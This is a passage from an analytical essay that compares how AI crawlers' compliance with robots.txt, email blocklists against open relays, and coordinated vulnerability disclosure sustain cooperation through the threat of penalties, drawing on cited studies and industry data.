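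### Pages taken for each visitor sent

Cloudflare measures the exchange by dividing the number of pages a company's bots request by the number of visits from that company's services. SEOmator compiled the monthly figures for 2026. The last column shows them as visitors per 10,000 pages.

| Company | Pages per visitor, January | Pages per visitor, October | Visitors per 10,000 pages, October |
|---|---|---|---|
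| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | about 2,600 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 484 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 782 | 13 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 4,049 | 2 |
| Mistral | 22 | no visits counted | 0 |

Both sources of these numbers benefit when site owners worry about crawling, because Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers and SEOmator sells search-optimisation tools and advice. The ratios also overstate the imbalance because they miss some visits. According to PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio*, Cloudflare recognises a visit by a header that names the page the user came from, and some apps, including Claude's, do not send one.

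OpenAI's ratio, for example, was 340 in September and more than doubled in October, yet visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's own site rose by 48%. ChatGPT's links had largely stopped passing the header, so Cloudflare could no longer tell where those visitors came from. Even if OpenAI really sent ten times as many visitors as Cloudflare counted, it would still crawl about 78 pages per visitor, about twenty times Google's rate.

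The changes within the year are informative despite these flaws. SEOmator attributes Anthropic's hundredfold improvement to Claude's answers starting to send clicks to the sites they cite. Perplexity, an AI search company, also links to its sources, but its crawling grew much faster than the visits it sent. So an AI company can restore part of the exchange within a year by changing its product, and can lose it again as quickly.

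Google's record is less clear than the table suggests. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said in May 2025 that Google was crawling 15 pages for every visitor it sent, up from 2 a decade earlier. In Cloudflare's published data, the figure for that July was 5.4. Cloudflare has never reconciled the two sets of figures, according to PPC Land.

### Which bots obey the file

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024, revised 2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues provide the best evidence that large AI companies comply with robots.txt. They built two small websites, one that banned all crawlers with a single rule and one that banned AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and crawled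 the site anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

Liu and colleagues also asked AI assistants to open pages on the two sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read robots.txt and stayed out. Apps in ChatGPT's store relied on 23 crawlers run by other companies. Of these, 20 never requested the file, and only one read and obeyed it.

A larger experiment in 2025 had bleaker results. Researchers changed the robots.txt rules on websites at their own institution and examined the logs of 36 sites over 40 days. The logs covered 130 bots that declared their names and many that did not. Bots were less likely to comply when the rules were stricter. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops receive AI agents, cites Kim and colleagues for this result. Some kinds of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt.

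The two studies can be reconciled. Both of Liu and colleagues' test sites imposed total bans, the strictest rule possible, and most of the large companies' crawlers still obeyed. Strictness alone therefore cannot explain the poor compliance in the other experiment, which included many more operators with less of a reputation to protect. The test sites also held only basic text and images, so a crawler would have gained almost nothing by ignoring their rules, whereas the institution's sites had content that somebody might want. The repeated game predicts the fall in compliance as rules tighten, because a crawler that obeys a ban on the whole site gives up all the content it was sent to collect, rather than the little it would lose to a ban on one folder.

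TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring to publishers, reports in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that the share of AI bot requests bypassing robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. The share had reached 30% by the last quarter of that year, according to Digiday. These figures count requests, so a few very active offenders can raise them even if most well-known crawlers comply. The data also come from TollBit's own customers, whose sites may not resemble the web as a whole.

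For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites had reached pages those sites disallowed, according to PPC Land (2026). The 15% covers only bots that open pages for users, while the 30% was a share of all AI bot scrapes, so the two figures don't show that violations halved. TollBit also counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised. Some operators of these fetchers have stopped promising to obey robots.txt, so the 15% may include fetchers that broke no promise.

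### OpenAI's exception for user requests

On December 9, 2025, OpenAI removed the language about robots.txt compliance from its documentation for ChatGPT-User. OpenAI now says there that the rules may not apply because a user initiates the visit. Perplexity takes the same position on its fetcher. In March 2026, Google added Google-Agent to a list of fetchers that it says generally ignore the file. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that all three of its bots comply.

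The case for the exception is that people don't check robots.txt before opening a page in a browser, and an assistant opening the same page on request is arguably just another browser. The standard does not settle the question. It defines crawlers broadly, as "automated clients", but its example is a search engine's program that follows links from page to page, whereas an assistant may open only one. Site owners can reply that a person with a browser sees the advertisements and may read more of the site, while an assistant takes the text to be read elsewhere.

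TollBit's figures suggest that OpenAI's practice changed before the company changed its wording on December 9, 2025. In the last quarter of that year, 42% of ChatGPT-User's scrapes reached sites that had explicitly blocked it. Only 23 of the quarter's 92 days fell on or after December 9. If the bot had obeyed until then and its traffic had been steady, the figure could not have exceeded about 25%, even if every later scrape had reached a site that blocked it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because other bots may have used ChatGPT-User's name and traffic may have surged in December. Liu and colleagues found that the bot obeyed when they tested it in November 2024.

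The exception covers crawling triggered by users, which grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*. AI companies also have the most to lose by obeying robots.txt here, because a user is waiting for an answer and may switch to a rival whose assistant can open the page. OpenAI still promises that its search crawler will obey robots.txt, but a site that disallows OAI-SearchBot disappears from ChatGPT's search answers. A site that disallows both bots can therefore lose its visibility in ChatGPT and still have its pages fetched.

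### Blocking, charging and their costs

Sites first responded by changing their robots.txt files. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites and found that more than 10% disallowed AI crawlers after companies announced the crawlers' names. By October 2026, according to SEOmator, 14.6% of the 4,367 files that Cloudflare examined on top domains disallowed GPTBot at least in part. Only 292 files disallowed OAI-SearchBot, while 332 explicitly allowed it. Many owners evidently treat OAI-SearchBot, which can bring them visitors, differently from GPTBot, which cannot.

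Large publishers could sell access to their pages because they were able to withhold it. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. Some of these deals require ChatGPT to link to the publisher's pages, which partly restores the old exchange of access for visitors by contract. However, Digiday reports that click-through rates have since fallen even for sites with licensing deals.

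Most small sites never reach that point. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and found that 0.7% to 3.8% of them opted out of AI training, depending on the country. When a website-building or hosting company opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of their sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. As with congestion control, software makers usually decided for their users.

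The numbers are low even though many artists are interested in using robots.txt. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 75% of the artists who had never heard of it said they would be likely to use it after reading an explanation. Yet of 293 artists with Squarespace sites, only 17% had turned on the one-click option that Squarespace offers.

A site that does not trust crawlers to obey robots.txt can block them, and some sites have little choice. New York University's Engelberg Center surveyed operators of online collections, some of whom learned about the growth in bot traffic only when it knocked their collections offline. Operators found robots.txt ineffective and turned to firewalls. But a bot can evade blocking by hiding its identity. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using an undeclared crawler that presented itself as an ordinary browser. Companies can also get pages from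 scraping vendors, many of which do not follow robots.txt by default, according to TollBit (2026).

Cloudflare has made blocking much easier. In October 2024, only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites that Liu and colleagues could classify had turned on its option to block AI bots. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. Since September 15, 2026, its default setting for pages with ads on new domains has blocked training crawlers and bots that act for users, but allowed search crawlers. Cloudflare treats an ad as a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. Because so many websites use Cloudflare, it can set terms for crawler operators, much as large mail providers do for email senders.

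Cloudflare also offered to charge AI companies for each crawl. In July 2026 it replaced those charges with payments to publishers based on whether an AI answer uses their content. This lets an AI company that can't send publishers visitors pay them instead, but it also gives Cloudflare a stake in keeping the dispute between publishers and AI companies on its network.

Blocking can hurt the site as well. According to PPC Land, researchers at the Rutgers and Wharton business schools estimated that blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt reduced news publishers' weekly traffic by about 7% within six weeks. The loss appeared in data on people's browsing, so it was not just a drop in bot visits. An earlier version of the study estimated that large publishers lost 23% of their monthly visits, and such a large revision is a reason to treat the new figure with some caution too. The researchers attributed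 most of the loss to publishers' brands appearing less often in AI answers, rather than to lost clicks from those answers.

If that explanation is right, a publisher that blocks alone hurts itself more than it hurts the AI company, which can cite a competitor instead. If many publishers block at once, the company has fewer substitutes, and each publisher is less likely to be replaced by a competitor. Default settings on a network as large as Cloudflare's could have that effect without any agreement among publishers, although the study did not test this.

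### Courts and new signals

In the European Union, robots.txt is gaining legal force. A 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine online text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has appropriately reserved that use, for example with a machine-readable notice. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations. A company whose crawler ignores a valid opt-out therefore risks legal consequences as well as damage to its reputation.

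Courts have not settled which notices are valid. Lawenda describes a Budapest appeal court that accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. An Amsterdam district court found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was insufficient. A Hamburg appeal court said that a notice may use any technology, but that it is disputed whether ordinary language is enough. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing in the Hamburg case for September 2026 and had not ruled by October.

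American law is also unsettled. In August 2026 a federal appeals court set aside a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent that worked inside its customers' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's choice not to give the agent a name that identified it as AI. Sites use such names to decide which bots to exclude, so a right to stay anonymous would weaken robots.txt and much of the blocking that backs it up.

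Several groups have proposed more precise signals. In September 2025 Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, which lets a site declare in robots.txt that it refuses AI training without refusing search. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on which opt-out protocols AI companies should recognise, but it had published no list by October 2026. *terms.txt* dismisses most of the newer files as "declarations with nothing behind them" and proposes a protocol for consent and compensation. More precise signals help crawler operators who intend to comply, because they show exactly what a site permits, but they give other operators no new reason to comply.

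### Why some companies still comply

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more to lose than an obscure scraping company. Their bots have well-known names, so sites can notice when one ignores robots.txt and block it. Publishers can refuse them licences, and European regulators can enforce the AI Act against them. The companies also need fresh pages for their search products, so they have a continuing reason to keep their access. This need is increasing. According to SEOmator, search and answer retrieval grew from 2.6% of AI bot requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in October.

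These pressures do not fully determine what a company does. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and need similar pages, yet Anthropic promises that its user-triggered bot will obey robots.txt and OpenAI makes no such promise. Anthropic may care more about its reputation, or it may lose less when a fetch fails because fewer people use its assistant, but there is not enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

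Google is the hardest company for sites to pressure because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI. A site can ask Google not to use its pages for AI training by disallowing Google-Extended, but Google-Extended is not a separate crawler. Googlebot still fetches the pages and Google decides afterwards how to use them, so the site can't tell from its logs whether Google has honored the request. To withhold the pages, the site would have to block Googlebot and lose its visitors from Google search. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* calls this a "Faustian bargain" for small sites.

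Cloudflare wants Google to use separate crawlers. To pressure Google, it announced in July 2026 that from September 15, customers who had chosen to block AI training would also block Googlebot unless they opted out of the change. Google will have a reason to split its crawler if enough customers accept the loss of search visitors, but it can ignore the threat if most opt out.

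## Email: refusing mail from servers that let spam through

In 1997, mail operators began acting together to refuse mail from servers that let spam through, whereas a website that blocks a crawler usually acts alone. Their threat was also stronger, because a mail server is nearly useless if other servers won't accept what it sends. They used that dependence to push careless operators into closing a loophole that spammers exploited. The threat had much less effect on the spammers themselves, and it changed once two companies were receiving a large share of the world's mail.

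### Why early servers relayed for strangers

When someone sends an email, their mail program passes it to their provider's server. That server looks up the recipient's domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and finds an MX record, which names the machine that receives the domain's mail. It then connects to that machine and delivers the message (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021, *Who's Got Your Mail?*). No central office runs email, and any domain owner can operate a server.

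Early servers also accepted messages meant for other servers' users and passed them along. A server that does this for anyone is called an open relay. RIPE, a forum of European network operators, says in its code of practice on bulk email that relaying once made the system very robust because one machine could work around another's configuration errors. DNS and better connections made this unnecessary, but mail programs kept the function.

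Spammers could send a relay one message with a long list of recipients, and the relay would make and deliver the copies. Using a relay also helped hide where the message came from. *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs* (Lindberg, 1999), which the IETF published as RFC 2505, describes the harm from such spam. A 10-kilobyte message to 10,000 customers of one provider took up 100 megabytes, so 40 such mailings would fill a state-of-the-art disk of the time. Many recipients paid for their connection by the minute, including the time spent downloading spam. The relay's owner had an overloaded machine and many complaints from angry strangers. Suing rarely helped, because the spammer and the recipients might be in the United States and the relay in Sweden.

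RFC 2505 said that mail server software must be able to refuse to relay mail for unauthorized users. Under its test, a server accepts a message only if the recipient belongs to a domain it serves or the connecting machine has permission to use it. The restriction mainly hurt travellers, whose laptops connected from unfamiliar addresses and could no longer send mail through the office server. RIPE's code went further and told providers to close their own open relays and to disconnect any customer's open relay until the customer fixed it.

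### How a blocklist enforces the rule

Neither document carried a penalty; that came from Paul Vixie, an internet engineer who had started blocking a bulk mailer called Cyber Promotions on his own systems. Many others followed his lead, according to *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, the Berkman Center's notes from a 1999 Harvard class at which he spoke. Iverson (2008) recalls in *MAPS ancient history* that Vixie's Realtime Blackhole List (RBL) of 1997 was the first blocklist that mail servers could consult through DNS. Vixie and a colleague, Dave Rand, founded the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) to run it.

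At first, Vixie's systems rejected all traffic from a listed network. In October 1997 his employee Eric Ziegast turned the list into a DNS lookup so that a server could refuse email alone, according to Vixie (2008), in *History Question*. Enforcement then went like this:

1. The list's operators find a server that relays for strangers, or a provider that tolerates spammers, and publish its numerical internet address.
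2. Each subscribing mail server checks the list when another machine connects, and refuses mail from any address it finds there.
3. The offender's customers discover that their messages are not arriving. They complain, or threaten to take their business elsewhere.
4. The offender closes the relay or expels the spammer, then asks the list's operators to remove the address.

In 1999 MAPS had three full-time staff and five volunteers, who added about 80 entries a week and removed about half as many. In May 1999 Iverson launched a competing list of open relays, which MAPS later took over. Another competitor, ORBS, tested servers automatically and listed them without notice. Vixie (2000) said ORBS's creators were reacting to MAPS's caution about whom to list.

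### The decline of open relays

Paul Hoffman of the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, tested 500 randomly chosen mail servers on five occasions by trying to send a message through each. *Allowing Relaying in SMTP* (Hoffman, 2002) reports the results.

| Date of test | Servers that relayed the message |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% |
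| August 2002 | 0.4% (2 of 500) |

Hoffman drew the servers from the addresses of people on the consortium's own mailing lists, who probably knew more about email than most. But the share of open servers also fell in British tests of corporate servers by the security firm NTA Monitor, from 91% in 1997 to 1% a few years later, according to LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out*.

Blocklists were not the only reason open relays closed. Owners also had a selfish reason to close them, since spammers were using up their machines' capacity, and buyers increasingly demanded software that could refuse to relay strangers' mail. *Stealth Blocking* (Vixie, 2001) quotes one administrator who thought that competent operators were already closing their relays before MAPS existed. The lists probably mattered most for operators who hadn't noticed the abuse or didn't care about it, but no survey separated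 them from the rest.

The repeated game does explain why the threat would have worked on them. Leaving a relay open saved only some configuration work, so the gain (T − R) was small. The loss from a breakdown (R − P) was large because operators run mail servers to reach other people's, and there was no second email network to join. Open relays were also easy to detect, since anyone could test for them the way Hoffman did.

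Refusing mail also took only one lookup per connection and saved the disk space that the spam would have filled, so each subscriber had a private reason to enforce the rule. Refusal penalized only the offending server, whereas a TCP sender cannot penalize an offender without also affecting compliant senders. The penalty ended when the operator fixed the server.

The threat of having mail refused was stronger when more servers used the MAPS list. In 2001 MAPS began requiring subscribers to pay or at least sign a contract. A former employee expected this to reduce the number of users, and so the list's power to make anyone reform (Spam Resource, *Ramblings about MAPS and RBL*, 2001).

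### Where refusal failed

Spam increased while open relays were disappearing. In *IMC Update for February, 1998*, Beertema (1998) expected a large fall in open relays to reduce spam, but conceded that this might be too optimistic. Hoffman concluded in 2002 that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. That goes a little too far, because spam might have grown even faster if the relays had stayed open. Lindberg predicted more accurately that even if 99% of servers refused to relay, spammers would use the remaining 1%, or pay more and connect directly to each recipient's server.

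Refusing mail from an address deters only people who want to use that address again. A spammer with a cheap dial-up account could abandon it after one mailing, so losing future use of it hardly mattered. RIPE's code was meant to make accounts harder to replace. A provider could forgive a first offence but had to close the account after a second within six months. It was also supposed to stop the same person from immediately opening another account, though the spammer could still try a different provider.

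Some providers willingly sold service to spammers. Vixie told the Harvard class that the RBL became necessary once companies started selling accounts that they wouldn't shut down for spamming. Steve Linford, who founded the blocklist organisation Spamhaus, blamed "the greed of a few carriers", according to a book chapter from O'Reilly. Spammers' fees gave these companies more to gain from defecting, so list operators raised the penalty by listing innocent customers as well. MAPS listed a whole block of 256 addresses at the hosting firm Media3 because some customers' websites sold spamming software, according to Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware*.

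Wider listings rely on customers being able to leave. Datamation's *Realtime Black Hole Lists* describes a company that asked how to get its mail server off the SPEWS blocklist. The company was told that SPEWS had targeted Sprint, the carrier that supplied its address, and that it could accept the listing, get Sprint to expel the spammers, or send its mail through someone else's server. But many users had no other provider in their area, and a carrier as big as Sprint was hard to avoid.

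The threat of refused mail didn't work on the owners of hijacked home computers either. They didn't know their machines were sending spam, and because they didn't run mail servers, they lost nothing when other servers refused it. In 2004 Spamhaus launched a separate list for machines that showed signs of infection. In 2007 it added its Policy Blocklist, which covers addresses that shouldn't send mail directly to other people's servers, including many home connections. Home users can still send mail by logging in to their provider's server. The Policy Blocklist isn't a punishment and covers these addresses whether or not they have sent spam, so it can block spam from hijacked machines without changing their owners' behaviour.

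Blocklists also caught servers whose operators had done little wrong. ORBS listed MIT, whose network manager could not control every computer on campus. MIT usually got off the list fairly quickly, and some companies that used ORBS made an exception for it. The class notes call this "Justice for the Mighty". MAPS warned subscribers that they would lose some legitimate mail.

Some firms went to court over the lists. In July 2000 a federal judge in Chicago temporarily barred MAPS from listing Yesmail, a marketing company with a database of 12 million email accounts (Computerworld, *Judge blocks Yesmail.com blacklisting*, 2000). Another judge refused a similar order to the research company Harris Interactive (InternetNews, *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case*). A third refused Media3's request and doubted that calling the firm "spam-friendly" was defamatory, because the description appeared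 to be accurate (McCullagh, *Federal judge denies order against Realtime Blackhole List*, 2001). MAPS still settled with Media3 in August 2001 and took the firm's servers off the list (InternetNews, *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case*, 2001). The courts never stopped the practice, but MAPS, a small organisation, had to keep defending it.

### The dispute over private power

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called the people who ran blocklists "vigilantes" and wrote, "This is not how policy should be made." A handful of unelected engineers could decide who was able to reach whom. Vixie admitted to the Harvard class that the project would sound pretty bad if it were someone else's.

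David Post, another legal scholar, replied in *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000) that the vigilantes could as easily be called activists. MAPS published an opinion but could not block anything itself, and each provider chose whether to act on that opinion. At the Harvard class, Post called this shunning and thought it milder than a law, which would have to define spam and could end in fines or prison. If a list was run badly, subscribers could switch to another.

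Subscribers exercised some control. When a critic said in 2000 that ORBS was going too far to become widely used, Vixie agreed and added that MAPS had narrowly avoided the same fate several times. Years later, Oprea wrote for the RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe, that it had reconsidered its use of Spamhaus after a member raised concerns.

But those cases involve subscribers, and the people who lose mail are usually the subscribers' customers. MIT's network manager pointed out that anyone in Cambridge who wanted broadband had to buy it from one company and accept whatever lists that company used. Jonathan Zittrain, who led the class, asked what would happen if the market shrank to one or two providers. Post answered that it had not shrunk that far, but that a lack of choice nationwide might change his analysis. He also said it would really bother him if Microsoft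 built the RBL into its software.

### Concentration among a few providers

Email has since moved much closer to the world Zittrain described. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that receive mail ran their own servers. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) puts the figure at 22.4% in July 2026, based on public DNS records for the million most popular domains. Google received mail for 21.8% of them, Microsoft for 16.8%, and the next largest company, the filtering service Proofpoint, for 1.9%.

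Older studies used different methods, so their results are hard to compare with these figures. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) put Google and Microsoft together at about 24%. According to *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024), Liu and colleagues put Google at 28.5% and Microsoft at 10.8% in data up to 2021, using a method that also detects customers hidden behind their own server names. Google's lower share in 2026 therefore does not necessarily mean that it lost customers.

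Mail hosting is less concentrated among less popular domains. About three-quarters of 30 million domains host their mail with companies other than the two largest providers, mostly regional hosts, according to DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026*. But counting domains understates the largest providers' power over people's mail, because gmail.com counts as one domain even though Gmail has an estimated 1.5 billion users, according to UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?*.

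Large providers also keep their own private blocklists. According to M3AAWG, an industry group, a sender on a public list can appeal to the list's operators, but a sender on a private one has to deal with the provider blocking the mail. Blocking may push email towards a few large providers, because an organisation whose mail keeps disappearing can solve the problem by moving to Google or Microsoft. Berezin says anyone who has tried to get mail accepted from a new server in 2026 knows how difficult it is. One reader who runs servers for family members replied that Gmail usually marks their mail as spam and that Microsoft's Hotmail claims they are on a blocklist.

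### Sender authentication

Mail servers use blocklists to judge a message by the numerical address of the machine that sent it. Three newer standards instead let a receiving server connect a message to a domain name, which a legitimate sender keeps when it changes machines.

| Standard | What the domain owner does | What the receiving server checks |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Lists in DNS the servers that may send its mail | Whether the connecting server is on the list |
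| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Has its server sign each message and publishes the matching key in DNS | Whether the signature fits the key and the message |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | Publishes a policy for mail that fails: none, quarantine or reject | Whether SPF or DKIM passed for the domain that the reader sees as the sender |

Authentication makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but it does not show that a sender is honest. A spammer can buy a domain and set up all three standards on it. The same problem came up in Vixie's class in 1999, when somebody suggested digital signatures and was told that spammers would make up their own. Authentication is useful because it gives receivers a more stable identity to which they can attach a reputation.

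Domain owners adopted SPF long before DMARC. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reported that 53.8% of popular domains that receive mail had SPF and 5.4% had DMARC. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reported that SPF had reached 79.3% of domains with an MX record. The 2018 share for DMARC works out to about 43,000 domains, and Berezin counted 458,467 domains with DMARC in July 2026.

### The bulk-sender rules

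Part of that increase came from an ultimatum in February 2024, when Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Google applies its rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Those senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and their marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscribing. They also have to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, so 15 reports for every 5,000 messages is too many. Yahoo imposed similar requirements without naming a daily volume.

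In May 2025 Microsoft introduced its own authentication rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com. That November, Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules.

Berezin's data show a jump in DMARC records after the 2024 rules. But Google and Yahoo accepted a policy of "none", with which a domain owner requests no action against mail that fails, and many owners did not adopt a stricter one. In July 2026, only 46.9% of the domains with DMARC records had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail, down 0.44 percentage points from a month earlier. The most common record, which 58,064 domains published, has a policy of "none" and no address for reports, and Berezin observes that it protects nobody.

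In 2017 the US government asked for more than Google did, directing civilian federal agencies to adopt DMARC and work up to the "reject" policy. Adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026). The comparison suggests that senders under pressure do what the rule requires and little else. It does not show that Google could get the same result from the whole internet, because the government could give its own agencies orders.

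Google and Microsoft may have kept their demands low because their own users want to receive the mail that a stricter rule would stop. Such a rule would block mail from shops, schools and clubs with badly configured servers. It would also disrupt mailing lists, which often alter messages in ways that break authentication. Senders as a group therefore still have some influence over what the large providers can require.

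A single small operator has almost no leverage over Google. If Google refuses its mail, it can't reach Gmail's users or the 21.8% of popular domains that Google serves. If it refuses Google's mail in return, Google's customers lose contact with one domain. In 1997 operators of roughly similar standing could threaten one another with the same loss, which gave them all a reason to keep relays closed. Google and Microsoft still depend on each other in this way, because neither could cut off the other without angering its own customers. Other operators comply with rules that the largest providers wrote and can change without the smaller operators' consent.

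## Vulnerability disclosure: giving vendors time to fix flaws

Mail operators enforced their rule by refusing an offender's mail. Someone who finds a security flaw in another company's software can instead threaten to publish it. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and keeps quiet for a set time. The vendor (whoever maintains the software) uses that time to write a fix, called a patch, credits the finder and does not sue. If the patch isn't ready by the deadline, the finder publishes the flaw anyway.

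The person who finds a flaw and the vendor who fixes it need each other. As Valsorda explains in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), the finder offers scarce insight and keeps the flaw secret long enough for the vendor to release a fix before attackers have an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. In return, the finder expects a prompt response and credit. The finder usually wants the fix too, and only the vendor can deliver it to everyone who runs the software. Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, thinks AI has removed most of what the two sides could offer each other.

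### From private reports to deadlines

In November 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found flaws reported them to CERT, which told the vendors and generally published an advisory only once a fix existed. A vendor could therefore leave a flaw unfixed without facing publicity, while any attacker who had also found it could keep using it.

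Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in 1993, gave impatient finders another place to report flaws. Subscribers posted full details, sometimes with exploit code, whether or not the vendor had a patch. This practice, called full disclosure, informed users and attackers at the same time.

Vendors could also threaten researchers with legal action. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard warned a research group called SnoSoft that it might sue under US copyright law over a published exploit for one of its operating systems, then backed down within days. Valsorda recalls that well-meaning researchers often faced legal threats or prosecution, and credits the full-disclosure movement with making the industry see how unreasonable this was. Vendors' side of the disclosure arrangement came to include a promise not to take legal action against researchers.

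In 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote down the terms of disclosure in RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. If the vendor answered and stayed in touch, the finder was supposed to help reproduce the flaw and to hold off publishing while the vendor had good reasons for needing more time. If the vendor went silent, the finder could publish. RFPolicy set no deadline for the fix itself. CERT set one that October, when it began publishing flaws 45 days after the first report even if no patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases.

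### What the threat does to vendors

A vendor that delays a fix saves engineering time, and its customers can't see the delay. Publishing the flaw exposes the delay and reveals the flaw to attackers, which lowers the vendor's payoff from a breakdown in cooperation (P in the repeated game) well below its payoff from cooperating. Many finders will never deal with the same vendor again, which would normally make cooperation hard to sustain. That matters less here because the finder already knows the flaw and can publish it without waiting for another round.

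Publishing an unpatched flaw hurts users as well as the vendor, so the vendor may doubt that the finder will do it. A fixed deadline makes the threat to publish more believable, because a finder who applies the same deadline to every vendor would damage their reputation for enforcing it if they made an exception.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how publishing a flaw affects how quickly vendors patch it. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment as before. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of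 the apparent effect of publication may come from the kind of flaw that became public early.

Disclosure can also increase attacks. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret until then, attacks on it spiked and then gradually declined, probably because attackers can use a patch to find the faulty code and many users are slow to install the patch.

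### Project Zero's 90 days

Google formed Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including its competitors' products. Project Zero tells the vendor in every report when the team will publish the flaw (Project Zero, 2019). A vendor's legal threats might make a lone researcher back down, but they were less likely to stop Project Zero because Google had its own lawyers.

The team soon enforced its deadline. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, which Microsoft said felt like a "gotcha", according to Tech Brew. It also published Apple flaws when Apple missed deadlines. In February, Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). It has changed its rules several times since.

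| From | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| 2014 | When the vendor releases a patch, or after 90 days |
| February 2015 | The same, with up to 14 days' grace |
| January 2020 | After 90 days, even if a patch came earlier |
| April 2021 | 30 days after a patch that met the deadline; otherwise after 90 days |
| November 2026 | After 90 days in all cases, with no grace period |
| February 2027 | After 60 days |
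| January 2028 | After 30 days |

Under the original rule, a vendor that patched quickly also let attackers read the details of the flaw sooner. The 2020 rule removed that disadvantage. The 2021 rule gave users an extra 30 days to install a patch before the details came out, as Paganini (2021) reported in *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy*.

By the start of 2020, vendors were fixing 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within the deadline, according to Security Magazine. Ryan Schoen's *A Walk through Project Zero Metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 93.4% of them and declined to fix 3.7%. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, and only one flaw that year went past both the deadline and the grace period. Over the three years, Linux developers averaged 25 days and Microsoft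 83, so Microsoft probably used nearly all the time it had.

Without a comparison group, these figures can't show how fast the same vendors would have moved with no deadline. Most of the flaws were in products from large companies that could afford security staff. Still, together with Arora and colleagues' result, the figures are good evidence that deadlines speed up vendors who have the staff to respond.

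Even after the original developer fixes a flaw, companies that build on that code may take a long time to ship the fix to their own users (Willis, 2025). In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to address this delay, which its deadline didn't cover. Within a week of reporting a flaw, the team would announce that it had done so and name the product, without giving technical details, so that those companies could prepare.

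### Buyers who want the flaw kept secret

A finder can also sell a flaw to someone who wants to keep it secret from the vendor. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. Such brokers resell exploits to governments. In the repeated game, their offers raise T, the payoff from defecting.

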